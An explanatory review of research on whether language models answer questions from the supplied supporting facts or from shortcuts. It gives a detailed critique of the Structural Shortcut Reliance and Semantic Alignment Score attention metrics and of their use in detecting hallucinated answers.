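# Structural shortcuts in transformer reasoning: do language models answer from the supporting facts?

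## What does it mean to answer from a shortcut?

People often ask a large language model about material they have given it, such as a few passages, a table, or a graph of linked facts. They usually check whether the answer is right, but a model can give the right answer without using the facts that justify it. Researchers call this a shortcut. The term's general meaning in machine learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their location, because the stars in the training pictures appeared only in the top right or bottom left. The network still did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the researchers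 moved the objects around. Nothing in the training data indicated that it should use shape instead of location.

A model asked about supplied facts is meant to find the relevant ones and combine them. A very small graph is enough to show how it can answer without doing this.

### A film example

Consider four facts about one film:

- Film A, directed by, P
- P, born in, City C
- Film A, stars, Q
- Q, born in, City D

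The question is where the director of Film A was born. The intended route goes from Film A to its director, P, along "directed by", then from P to City C along "born in". These two links are the supporting facts. The route has to pass through P, although P appears in neither the question nor the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call such an item the *bridge entity*. They write a two-step fact as r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃, which here is born-in(directed-by(Film A)) = City C.

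A model might instead answer City D by starting at Film A, moving to a person attached to the film (Q), and reporting that person's birthplace. This route matches "Film A" and "born" but ignores "director". The answer is wrong, but the same rule gives the right answer whenever a director stars in their own film, so a test made up of such films would never reveal the shortcut.

A model might also answer City C without using the graph. If Film A is a real film, its director's birthplace may have appeared in the training data. An answer recalled from that data would be identical to one reached by the intended route.

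### How a graph or table reaches the model

Each of the four facts is a *triple*: a subject, a relation and an object. A *knowledge graph* is a collection of triples in which the object of one can be the subject of another, so facts link into chains. Each step along a chain is a *hop*, and the film question needs two. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) defines the *answer path* as the triples that a correct database query passes through to reach the answer. A *distractor* is a genuine triple from the same neighbourhood that is not on the path. Both facts about Q are distractors.

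Language models read sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a graph has to be written out as text first. This step is called *linearisation*. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) writes each triple as a plain string and lists the strings before the question. One such string, from a benchmark of film questions called MetaQA, is "Conspiracy release_year 2001". For tables, the paper turns each cell into a triple made of the row's entity, the column header and the cell's value.

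More commonly, a table goes into the prompt row by row or column by column. The choice matters because it changes which entries are next to each other, even though the content stays the same. Suppose a table lists the film's people under the columns Person, Role and Birthplace. Writing it by rows keeps "P, director, City C" together. Writing it by columns produces three lists, "P, Q", "director, star" and "City C, City D", and the model has to match "director" with "City C" by their positions in the lists.

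Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. One of the two main parts of each layer, *attention*, moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads. For each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Just before the model writes the name of a city, a head might place 0.6 of its weight on the tokens of "P born in City C" and spread the other 0.4 over the rest of the prompt. The total weight on a set of tokens is the *attention mass* on that set.

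*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes the *feed-forward* part as one small network that runs separately and identically at every token position. It cannot access other tokens directly, so it can only transform the information that attention has already brought to that position.

Many researchers locate a model's *parametric memory*, meaning information learned in training rather than given in the prompt, in its feed-forward layers. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that they behave like a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, a layer computes FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V. Each row of K is a key that responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching row of V pushes the output towards particular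 next words. The team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for each.

In a popular account of transformers, attention retrieves information from the prompt and feed-forward layers supply stored facts. This is only a fair first approximation. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, disabled and restored parts of several model families and found that GPT models fit this account. In Qwen-based models, however, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recalling facts than the feed-forward layers did. Measuring attention therefore does not cleanly separate the use of information in the prompt from the recall of stored facts.

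### Four kinds of shortcut

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a model can answer without following the chain of supporting facts: recalling the answer, following a shorter path that the question writers overlooked, and exploiting a surface cue. Surface cues include both which words occur together and where words appear. These are rather different, so it is more convenient to count four shortcuts.

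*Recall from parametric memory* is the case where the model already knows City C. Recall can account for much of a benchmark score. Canedo asked six models questions about entities in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. When the prompt contained the right facts and allowed the models to use their own knowledge as well, they scored 0.627. With no facts, they still scored 0.299. Telling them to answer only from the provided facts, when there were none, cut that to 0.035, so how much recall shows up depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

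A model that answers from memory can still reason in steps. It can recall who directed the film, then recall where that person was born, without writing down either step. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for this *latent reasoning* with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the model internally recalls Stevie Wonder and then uses what it knows about him. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed the full pathway, although on average the evidence for the second hop was only moderate. A model that works this way takes both hops but doesn't use the supplied graph.

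*Word or entity association* is a cruder shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) say a model can take a shortcut when it can answer correctly from only part of the question. In their example, the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year, by completing a sentence that ends with "the country of". The model is meant to work out that she was born in 1984, then recall who hosted the Games that year. But it may answer "United States" without using the year, either because it has often seen that name alongside "Scarlett Johansson" or because it favours that name after "the country of". In an earlier dataset built to test this kind of reasoning, 85% of the questions were open to such shortcuts.

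In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT correctly named Leonardo DiCaprio when asked who both produced "Gardener of Eden" and acted in "J. Edgar". It also named him almost every time when the prompt contained only the two titles and the word "actor". When a chain of descriptions replaced "J. Edgar", the model answered Adam Sandler, possibly because "Eden" suggests "Adam".

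The line between recall and association is blurry, since both come from training. One way to tell them apart is to change the relation in the question. A model that remembers where P was born should answer differently when asked where P died, while a model that has only learned that "Film A" and "City C" go together will probably say City C again. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an error of this sort. Given a sentence that says only that Bill Gates visits a Microsoft building, a model may still report his relation to Microsoft as "founder".

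*A shorter route in the input* is the least objectionable of the four. If the film graph had a fifth triple, "Film A, director's home town, City C", the model could answer in one hop. The graph would still support that answer, and the model would have used the graph to reach it. The model would skip only the step through P that the question was meant to test, which is arguably the fault of whoever wrote the question.

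*Position and format cues* come from how the material is laid out. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on lookups in tables of 256 cells. The models had to find the row with a given value in one column and return that row's entry in another column. On tall tables (64 rows, 4 columns), writing the table row by row beat writing it column by column by 42 to 54 percentage points. On wide tables (4 rows, 64 columns), writing it column by column was better by 35 to 59 points. The mistakes also followed the layout. When one Qwen model read wide tables written row by row, it returned something from the correct row in 69% of cases and something from the correct column in only 4%. The model seems to take entries that are nearby in the text, though the experiment did not identify the mechanism.

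Canedo found much less sensitivity in larger and newer models that read triples. Five orderings made no measurable difference. The spread between the best and worst of seven formats was 0.234 on one-hop questions but only 0.036 on three-hop ones, though the two groups of questions came from different benchmarks. Model size may explain part of the contrast with the table results. Another likely reason is that each triple includes its relation, while a cell in a long row is linked to its column only by position.

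### Three questions about one answer

Suppose the model answers City C and adds, "P directed Film A, and P was born in City C." This raises three separate questions: is the answer right, did it depend on the supporting facts, and does the stated reasoning match how the model reached the answer?

The answer is right, and the explanation is true of the film. But if the model would have said City C with both triples missing, the explanation is a false account of how the model reached its answer. A model can also follow both triples and print only "City C", with no reasoning. Or it can follow both triples but garble the city's name, which makes the answer wrong even though it depended on the right facts.

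Accuracy measures only whether a model's answer is right. Tao and colleagues point out that a well-formed chain of supporting facts shows what would justify an answer, but not what a particular model needed to give it. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as removing a fact and asking the question again.

A written explanation does not by itself show whether a model answered from the supporting facts. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the rationale accompanying a question and recorded the final answer and a judgement of whether the evidence supported it. On questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, swapping an entity in the rationale changed 41% of the support judgements but only 6.5% of the answers. This shows that an answer can stay the same even when the stated reasoning for it no longer holds. It does not show that models misreport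 their own reasoning, because the experimenters altered the rationales.

### Two opposed uses of the word

In most of this literature, taking a shortcut means leaving out a supporting fact. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, uses the word for models that bypass the intermediate steps, either through a direct link between subject and answer or through a surface pattern. All four kinds of shortcut above fit that description.

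Li, Han and colleagues (2026) use "shortcut" in almost the opposite sense. They mean the answer path itself, the smallest set of triples that connects the question to the answer. They consider a model too reliant on the shortcut when it attends heavily to those triples and only lightly to everything else, and they score this imbalance as Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR).

Suppose a model in the film graph example attends only to "Film A, directed by, P" and "P, born in, City C", and answers City C because of them. It has taken no shortcut in the common use of the word, but in the other use this is the most extreme case possible.

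Li, Han and colleagues defend their choice by suggesting that the answer path may trigger a likely answer through learned association, while the surrounding facts supply the constraints needed to check it. This is plainly right for some questions. For example, the row for the earliest film in a table can't confirm that it came out first without the other rows. But the surrounding facts in the film graph concern Q, and knowing where Q was born doesn't help confirm where P was born.

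An earlier preprint from the same group, Li, Han and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, combines the two uses of "shortcut". It was inspired by the 2023 work on deceptive associations, in which models skip steps of a reasoning chain even when the whole chain is available. It measures attention on the shortest path from question to answer and treats a high value as a warning sign of hallucination. Yet skipping a step should, if anything, draw attention away from part of that path. The two ideas would be compatible if attention concentrated on one eye-catching triple of the path and missed the next, but the total over the whole path cannot distinguish that case from a careful reading of both triples. The preprint's experiments also used one-hop questions, which have no intermediate step to skip.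 It is clearer to keep "shortcut" for an answer that skips a required fact, and to call the other pattern a concentration of attention on the answer path.

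## How is shortcut reliance computed from attention?

Structural Shortcut Reliance is calculated for each answer a model gives, as the share of its attention on the answer path minus the share on everything else. Li and colleagues published the measure under that name in July 2026, but their December 2025 preprint called it Path Reliance Degree (PRD). Both papers use the same formula and report the same median score in the main experiment, 0.727.

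The score is easy to calculate. Researchers make most of the choices that affect it beforehand, when they decide which facts to show the model and which of those facts count as the path.

### Choosing the facts

The main experiment uses questions from MetaQA, the film benchmark. Each question comes with a piece of a knowledge graph and a stored correct answer, usually called the *gold answer*. Li and colleagues took these pieces from earlier work instead of retrieving their own, so that they could study how a model handles facts without having to worry about whether a search had found them. They then prepared each question as follows:

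1. Find the question entities by matching whole words in the question against the names in the graph.
2. Search outwards from each question entity to each gold answer, one hop at a time, for up to three hops. Ignore the direction of the links, and keep every shortest path.
3. Put all the triples on those paths into a set, S.
4. Collect the neighbours, which are the other triples that touch an entity on a path. Give a triple 3 points for touching a path entity, 2 for touching a question entity and 2 for touching an answer. Add the highest scorers until there are 20 triples in all.
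5. Check that at least one gold answer is still reachable.
6. Write each triple as a string and put the list before the question, with an instruction to return only the answers, each after the marker "ans:", and no reasoning.

In the film graph, S contains "Film A, directed by, P" and "P, born in, City C". The triple "Film A, stars, Q" includes Film A, so it scores 5 and joins the list. But "Q, born in, City D" shares no entity with the path, so these steps, applied strictly, leave it out. This makes the test easier than it looks, because the prompt no longer contains City D, the most plausible wrong answer.

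The points also can't rank neighbours when a one-hop question names a single entity. Every entity on the question's paths is then either that entity or an answer, so every neighbour scores exactly 5, and the selection must depend on something other than the score. It is also somewhat unclear how the scoring was applied in practice, because a worked example in the preprint doesn't match the formula. For the question of what genre *Titanic* belongs to, the example gives "Romance, isGenreOf, Notebook" 2 points, but the formula would give 5 because Romance is both on the path and the answer.

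A more serious problem is that the search uses only the connections between entities and doesn't check whether the relations fit the question. If Q, the star, was also born in City C, the route through Q is as short as the route through P, so both facts about Q go into S even though neither is about the director's birthplace. If the graph also contains "Film A, director's home town, City C", that one-hop link becomes the only shortest path, and the two facts the question was written to test count as surrounding context. S often matches the supporting facts, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will.

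### The formula

Li and colleagues add up the attention weight on tokens in S, add up the weight on the remaining tokens, and subtract. They do this for every head in every layer and for every answer token, meaning the tokens after "ans:", and take the average:

SSR = (1 / (L · H · |A|)) · Σ (α_S − α_rest)

Here L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads in each layer, and |A| is the number of answer tokens. α_S is the attention mass that one head places on the path at one answer token, and α_rest is the mass it places on everything else. The score ranges from −1, when none of the attention is on the path, to +1, when all of it is. Li and colleagues interpret a low or negative score as a sign that the model is drawing on wider evidence.

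We can work this out by hand for a hypothetical model with one layer and two heads that answers "City C" in two tokens. For simplicity, we assume that the four film triples are the whole input.

| Head and answer token | Film A, directed by, P | P, born in, City C | Film A, stars, Q | Q, born in, City D | Path minus rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, "City" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
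| Head 1, "C" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Head 2, "City" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Head 2, "C" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The SSR is the average of the last column, 0.45. Now take a model that uses the star instead of the director and answers City D, with average weights of 0.15, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.40 on the same four triples. Its SSR is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. This model has taken a shortcut in the ordinary sense, and its score is far lower than that of the model that used the right facts.

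The average weights every head equally. Llama-2-7B, the model in the main experiment, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a head that only looks up the answer contributes about a thousandth of the score.

The formula is also slightly ambiguous about timing. It takes attention from the positions of the answer tokens, but in a model of this kind, attention at one position helps to predict the *next* token. The attention used to predict the first answer token is therefore one position earlier, at the end of "ans:". Taken literally, the formula misses this attention and includes attention from the last answer token, after the answer is complete. Code that records attention at each generation step would avoid this. The difference could matter quite a lot for an answer of one or two tokens.

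### What counts as the rest?

If the path and the rest together receive all the attention, the formula simplifies. Call the path's share p. The rest gets 1 − p, so

SSR = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

In the table above, the path's average share is 72.5%, so the formula gives 2 × 0.725 − 1 = 0.45. By the same formula, the reported median of 0.727 means that about 86% of attention fell on the answer path.

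That share is surprisingly large because, according to the preprint, the path typically accounts for only two to four of the 20 triples. A real prompt also contains instructions, the question, formatting marks and any part of the answer the model has already written. Li and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that some heads repeatedly attend to special markers or grammatical relations. These heads would lower the path's share.

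The simplification depends on S and its complement covering the whole input, and Li and colleagues state this as an assumption. It holds if "the rest" really means every other token. But they also describe the rest as the "relational environment" that helps to check the answer, which fits the other triples and hardly fits an instruction about output format. Suppose that, on average, 0.30 of the attention goes to the path, 0.10 to the other triples and 0.60 to everything else in the prompt. The score then depends on which reading one adopts:

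| What counts as the rest | Path | Rest | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other token | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Only the other triples | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Only the other triples, with weights rescaled to add up to one | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the preprint, Li and colleagues describe PRD as comparing path tokens with all other tokens, as in the first row. The size of the median fits the third row better. There, 86% would be a share of the attention paid to facts, and the share of attention overall could be much smaller. The text of the papers does not make clear which definition was used. Comparing new scores with the published ones would require matching how the group's released code treats the instructions and the question.

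### The score depends on the size of the path

A model with no preference would spread its attention evenly over 20 triples of equal length. If one of them is on the path, the path gets 5% of the attention and SSR is −0.90. With two it is −0.80, with four it is −0.60, and with ten it is 0. In general, k path triples out of 20 give an SSR of k/10 − 1.

So the score can change by nearly a whole point while the model's behaviour stays the same. This could easily happen with film questions. "Who directed Film A?" usually has one answer and one path triple. "Which films did P direct?" might have ten answers, and the procedure would put ten triples into S because it keeps every shortest path. A higher score on the second question would not show that the model's attention was more concentrated. If questions with many answers are also harder, wrong answers could come with higher SSR for this reason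 alone.

Padding can have a similar effect. When a question has too few triples to fill the list, the preprint's procedure repeats them until there are 20. If a question has five triples, two of them on the path, then eight of the 20 entries after padding are copies of path triples. If all the copies count as part of S, the score for even attention rises from −0.80 to −0.20. A triple's length also affects the score, because attention falls on tokens and a triple with a long film title has more tokens to receive weight.

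One remedy would be to compare the path's share of attention with the share it would get if attention were spread evenly across the triples. Suppose a path receives 86% of the attention on the facts. That is 8.6 times its even share if the path contains two of 20 triples, but only 1.7 times if it contains ten. SSR is about 0.72 in both cases.

Li and colleagues ran two checks on how they build the input, though neither deals with path size. In one, they shuffled the triples that were not on the path and recomputed SSR. The new scores ranked the questions in much the same order as the old ones, with a rank correlation of 0.881, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that the order of the non-path triples matters little. But they kept the path triples in place, so they did not test whether the position of the path itself affects the score. That would be worth testing,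 since the preprint describes listing the path triples first.

In the other check, they enlarged S to include some neighbouring facts and found that wrong answers still scored higher than right ones. Enlarging S would have raised the scores, because moving a triple into S adds its attention to one side of the subtraction and removes it from the other. The check therefore supports the direction of the difference between right and wrong answers, but gives no reason to treat any particular value of SSR as high.

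### A skipped hop does not show

SSR first sums attention over the whole path. Suppose one model places 0.35 of its attention on the triple "Film A, directed by, P" and 0.35 on "P, born in, City C", while another places 0.70 on the second triple and none on the first. Both have 0.70 on the path and 0.30 elsewhere, so both get an SSR of 0.40.

The second model found a birthplace without attending to the fact that identifies whose birthplace is needed. Reporting each hop's attention share separately would show this, because the smaller of the two shares is 0.35 for the first model and 0 for the second.

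Even then, the zero would be a reason to look further, but it would not prove that the model skipped a step. The question comes after the facts in the prompt, so the model may have retrieved P from the first triple while processing the question. Attention from the answer tokens would not show that.

### Tables use a narrower set

For tables, Li and colleagues define S differently. A triple belongs to S only if it contains the answer cell and either contains an entity from the question or matches a column the question asks about. S usually has one or two triples.

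In the film example, the table of people, roles and birthplaces becomes the triples "P, Role, director" and "P, Birthplace, City C", and the corresponding two for Q. To find where the director was born, a reader has to use the first triple to pick the row and the second to get the city. Only the second contains the answer, so only it goes into S, and the first becomes part of the surrounding context.

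The table definition therefore penalizes a model for attending to both supporting facts. If a model puts 0.40 of its attention on each of P's two triples and 0.20 on Q's, a definition that counted both supporting facts would give an SSR of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The table definition gives 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Scores for tables therefore seem hard to compare directly with scores for graphs, even where the underlying facts are the same.

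Some table questions do not fit the definition. The answer to "How many of these people were born in City C?" is 1, which appears in no cell, so no triple contains it and S is empty.

### The Semantic Alignment Score

A model can attend to a fact without using its content. Li and colleagues therefore pair SSR with a second measure, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), which compares the model's encoding of the supplied facts with its internal state while answering.

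A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, and updates the list at every layer. For each answer token, Li and colleagues take the hidden state h from near the top of the model, at the last layer but one. They also run each supplied triple through the same model and obtain a single list of numbers, g, for the whole triple. In the preprint by Li and colleagues, g is the average of the hidden states of the triple's tokens. The comparison between h and g is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each answer token keeps only its best match, and SAS is the average over the T answer tokens:

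SAS = (1/T) · Σ max cos(h, g)

The maximum runs over the *supporting context set*, which the preprint calls the target expansion set. For graphs, it consists of S plus neighbouring triples. An appendix to the published paper by Li and colleagues restricts the neighbours to relations from a chosen list, such as "directed_by" or "genre", and lets each entity add at most three neighbours. The whole set can contain at most 20 triples. For tables, the set contains any triple that involves a question entity, the answer cell or a relevant column, so the cell that names P as director could at least qualify here through its column.

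Suppose the first token of "City C" has similarities of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.25 to the three triples in the set, and the second has 0.28, 0.38 and 0.20. The highest similarities for the two tokens are 0.42 and 0.38, so SAS is their average, 0.40, slightly above the main experiment's median of 0.374. SAS can in theory range from −1 to 1, but the preprint restricts it to 0 to 1 in practice.

A high SAS shows only that the answer closely resembles at least one fact in the context set, which is weaker than Li and colleagues' interpretation that the model has integrated the supporting context. S is part of that set, so an answer that resembles "P, born in, City C" and nothing else can score as well as one that reflects every fact in the graph. The best match can also be a distractor. If "Q, born in, City D" is in the set, a model that answers City D might get a high SAS from that triple. Because only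 the maximum counts, adding more facts can raise the score but never lower it.

They also present SAS as a measure of the feed-forward layers, where they expect stored knowledge to override the supplied facts. But the hidden state accumulates contributions from both attention and feed-forward layers. A low score could come from either, or from the mismatch in comparing a single token with the average of a whole triple. Attributing it to the feed-forward layers would require measuring their contribution separately.

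### Neither score works without the correct answer

The search for shortest paths ends at the gold answer, so S, and therefore SSR, can't be computed without it. Neither can SAS, because its context set is derived from S. The choice of facts in the prompt also depends on the gold answer, because the procedure always includes the path and gives extra points to triples that contain the answer.

This is reasonable for a laboratory study, since researchers who want to know how a model treats the right facts have to know which facts those are. It is a much bigger problem for the practical use that Li and colleagues propose, detecting wrong answers from the two scores. Their preprint describes the detector as needing no labelled answers, but someone who could compute its inputs in the way the papers describe would already have the correct answer and could compare it with the model's.

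Searching instead for paths to the model's own answer would make the score usable on new questions, but it would also change what the score measures. In the earlier example, the model answered City D and put 0.80 of its attention on the two facts about Q. Its SSR was −0.60 when measured against the path to City C, but it would be +0.60 against the path to City D, which runs through exactly those two facts. If the model names a city that isn't in the graph, there is no path to measure.

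## Do wrong answers come with more attention to the answer path?

On average, wrong answers come with more attention to the answer path, but in the main experiment the difference is tiny, and in some groups of answers it is reversed. The companion score, SAS, separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, though not well enough to tell whether a single answer is right.

### The main experiment

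Li and colleagues drew 5,000 one-hop questions at random from MetaQA and gave them to Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023. The model always output its most likely next token, so each question produced one fixed answer. They then compared each of the two scores between right and wrong answers.

They count an answer as wrong, and call it a *hallucination*, if it does not match the gold answer exactly and its F1 score is below 0.3. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answer that is in the gold answer) with recall (the share of the gold answer that the model gave). The rule is fairly lenient. If the gold answer is "Romance" and the model lists "Romance, Drama, Comedy, Action", precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.4 and the answer passes despite three wrong genres.

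The rule also accepts a correct answer regardless of its source, even if the model recalled it from training. The experiment therefore tests whether SSR is higher when answers are wrong, not whether it is higher when they lack support.

| Score | t | Effect size (d) | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | −3.31 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| SAS | 10.96 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

SSR was higher for wrong answers (the negative signs), and SAS was higher for right ones (the positive signs). Judging by the t-values, neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p is about 0.0009 for SSR and far smaller for SAS). But t grows with the number of answers, and with 5,000 answers even a very small difference can be significant.

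The effect sizes, which Li and colleagues give only in the preprint, are more informative. They measure the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. For SSR, d is 0.18, which means that the scores of right and wrong answers overlap almost completely. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen wrong answer would have a higher SSR than a randomly chosen right one only about 55% of the time. It would have a lower SAS about 66% of the time. The correlations are also weak, with SSR accounting for about 0.2% of the variation in whether answers were right and SAS for about 2%.

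We can also estimate the gap on SSR's own scale. Answers in the upper half of the SSR range averaged about 0.75, and those in the lower half about 0.70. If the distribution is bell-shaped, right and wrong answers differed by around 0.006 on average, or 0.3 percentage points of attention.

### Attention and alignment together

Li and colleagues next split the answers into four groups at the median of each score. They ran the same analysis on two-hop MetaQA questions and on 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about tables. The percentages below are the share of wrong answers in each group.

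| SSR | SAS | MetaQA, one hop | MetaQA, two hops | WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

The low-SAS group has more errors than the high-SAS group in all three datasets, whether SSR is high or low. Some of these differences are small, such as 10.9% against 9.5%.

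SSR is much less consistent. Among low-SAS answers to one-hop questions, those with high SSR were wrong about half as often as those with low SSR (10.9% against 22.2%). At two hops, the high-SSR group was wrong about three times as often (54.4% against 18.4%). Trusting low-SAS answers when attention is focused (high SSR), based on the one-hop data, would therefore be badly misleading on two-hop questions.

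In the preprint, Li and colleagues call the one-hop result "counterintuitive". They suggest that a model which spreads its attention without incorporating the facts may rely on scattered, weakly grounded signals, and that this is worse than relying too heavily on one path. A simpler explanation is that the model failed to pick up the relevant fact in these cases. Its attention to the triple containing the answer was lower, and its internal state did not closely resemble any of the supplied facts, so more wrong answers would be expected.

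In the one-hop experiment, the model's attention was mostly on the path for both low-SSR and high-SSR answers, so it would also be misleading to attribute the low-SSR answers to broad attention. The two low-SSR groups had average SSRs of 0.701 and 0.707, and the two high-SSR groups 0.752 and 0.754. If the path and the rest account for all the attention, about 85% of it was on the path in the low groups and 88% in the high groups.

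The one-hop table raises some doubt about the overall direction. If the four groups were equally large, 13.6% of the low-SSR answers would be wrong, compared with 10.2% of the high-SSR answers. The groups may differ in size, although splitting at both medians makes the low-low group the same size as the high-high group. The low-SSR half would have fewer errors only if the low-low group held less than about 16% of all answers, and the correlation of −0.26 between SSR and SAS suggests it held about 21%. So wrong answers were quite possibly more common in the low-SSR half, even though their average SSR was higher. This could happen if a minority of wrong answers had especially high SSR.

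Li and colleagues conclude that weak grounding, as measured by low SAS, is necessary but not sufficient for severe hallucination. The two-hop results don't fit this conclusion well, because 36.4% of answers with high SSR and high SAS were wrong, twice the error rate of answers that were low on both. For two-hop questions, SSR is a more useful predictor of errors than SAS.

The table results offer little support for any account. The model answered more than 80% of questions wrong in every attention group, and the best and worst groups differed by less than seven percentage points. These scores are also hard to compare with those for graphs because the path is defined more narrowly for tables.

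### Longer chains and newer models

The average difference between right and wrong answers is more stable than the four-group pattern. SSR was higher for wrong answers in every dataset that Li and colleagues tested, including three-hop MetaQA questions and ComplexWebQuestions, a benchmark with chains of up to four hops:

| Dataset | SSR, right answers | SSR, wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
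| MetaQA, two hops | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.092 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 0.642 | 0.734 | 0.092 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 0.523 | 0.595 | 0.071 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 0.493 | 0.563 | 0.070 |

These gaps are all far larger than the one-hop estimate of 0.006, and all are statistically significant (p < 0.01 for ComplexWebQuestions and p < 0.001 for the others). Two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed differences in the same direction in the main experiment (p < 0.001), but the paper does not report their averages.

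Li and colleagues explain the changing role of SSR by arguing that attention patterns vary with the complexity of the task and the format of the facts. But complexity alone can't explain the reversal between one and two hops, because the group with low SSR and low SAS had the most errors at three hops, as it did at one. Li and colleagues also report that the four groups in ComplexWebQuestions ranked in the same order as in the one-hop experiment. The two-hop result is the exception, and it is not clear why.

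A simpler explanation for the average gaps is the number of triples on the path. If attention is spread evenly, each extra path triple in a prompt of 20 adds 0.10 to SSR. That is slightly more than the gap at two or three hops and many times the gap at one hop. So if the questions the model got wrong had one more path triple on average, evenly spread attention would produce a difference of the reported size.

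Wrong answers might come with more attention to the answer path because questions with many correct answers, and so many path triples, may be harder to pass. If the scoring compares the model's whole list with the whole gold list, a model that correctly names one of ten films has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, so the answer counts as a hallucination even though it contains nothing false. A model that names the only correct answer to another question passes. Li and colleagues do not compare right and wrong answers whose paths are the same size, which would be the most direct way to rule out this explanation.

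The two robustness checks described earlier do not settle this, because neither holds the number of correct answers constant. One shuffled the triples outside the path, which gave the rank correlation of 0.881, and the other widened the path.

### Can the scores detect a wrong answer?

Li and colleagues also built a detector to flag wrong answers. They sampled 37,500 one-hop questions from MetaQA's training set, collected answers from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees. They used 80% of the sample for training and the rest for validation.

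The main measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

The preprint and the published paper report different results for the combination of SSR and SAS. In the preprint, where SSR is still called PRD, Li and colleagues describe a detector that uses the two scores together with surface features of the answer. These are its length, how repetitive it is, its average word length, its share of unique words, whether it has the "ans:" prefix, and how many commas and question marks it contains. They then test different sets of inputs:

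| Inputs in the preprint | AUC, Llama-2-7B | AUC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SSR only | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS only | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| SSR and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| SSR, SAS and surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |

In the published paper, Li and colleagues describe a detector trained on SSR and SAS and list no surface features. In their test of different inputs, the rows for SSR alone and SAS alone match the preprint. The only other row, labelled "SSR + SAS", gives 0.833 and 0.851, which are the preprint's figures for the version with surface features. The figures 0.657 and 0.673 do not appear.

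Both documents also include a table comparing the detector with other methods, where its AUC is 0.834 for Llama and 0.853 for Qwen. The published paper labels the detector "SSR + SAS" in that table, and the preprint labels it "GGA (PRD + SAS)", using the detector's name, GGA. The preprint's label doesn't mention the surface features, but its description of the detector includes them.

In the preprint's breakdown, SSR contributes very little. Used alone, it performs close to chance for Llama and practically at chance for Qwen. Adding it to SAS raises the AUC by 0.025 for Llama and 0.040 for Qwen, while adding the surface features raises it by about 0.18 for both models. Neither document reports a detector that uses only the surface features, so we cannot tell how much SSR and SAS would add to checking an answer's length and punctuation. Comma counts could be informative in this benchmark because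 they show roughly how many items the model listed.

Even the strongest version makes many mistakes. For Llama, 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong, and it caught 52% of all wrong answers. For Qwen, the figures were 40% and 55%.

The comparison with other methods is weaker than it looks. Three of the six alternatives measure whether an answer agrees in meaning with a reference text. According to the preprint's main text, that reference is the gold answer, but according to its appendix, the code used the question instead. One of these methods checks whether the answer contradicts the reference. A question such as "Who directed Film A?" makes no claim, so neither a right nor a wrong name can contradict it. These methods scored between 0.487 and 0.691.

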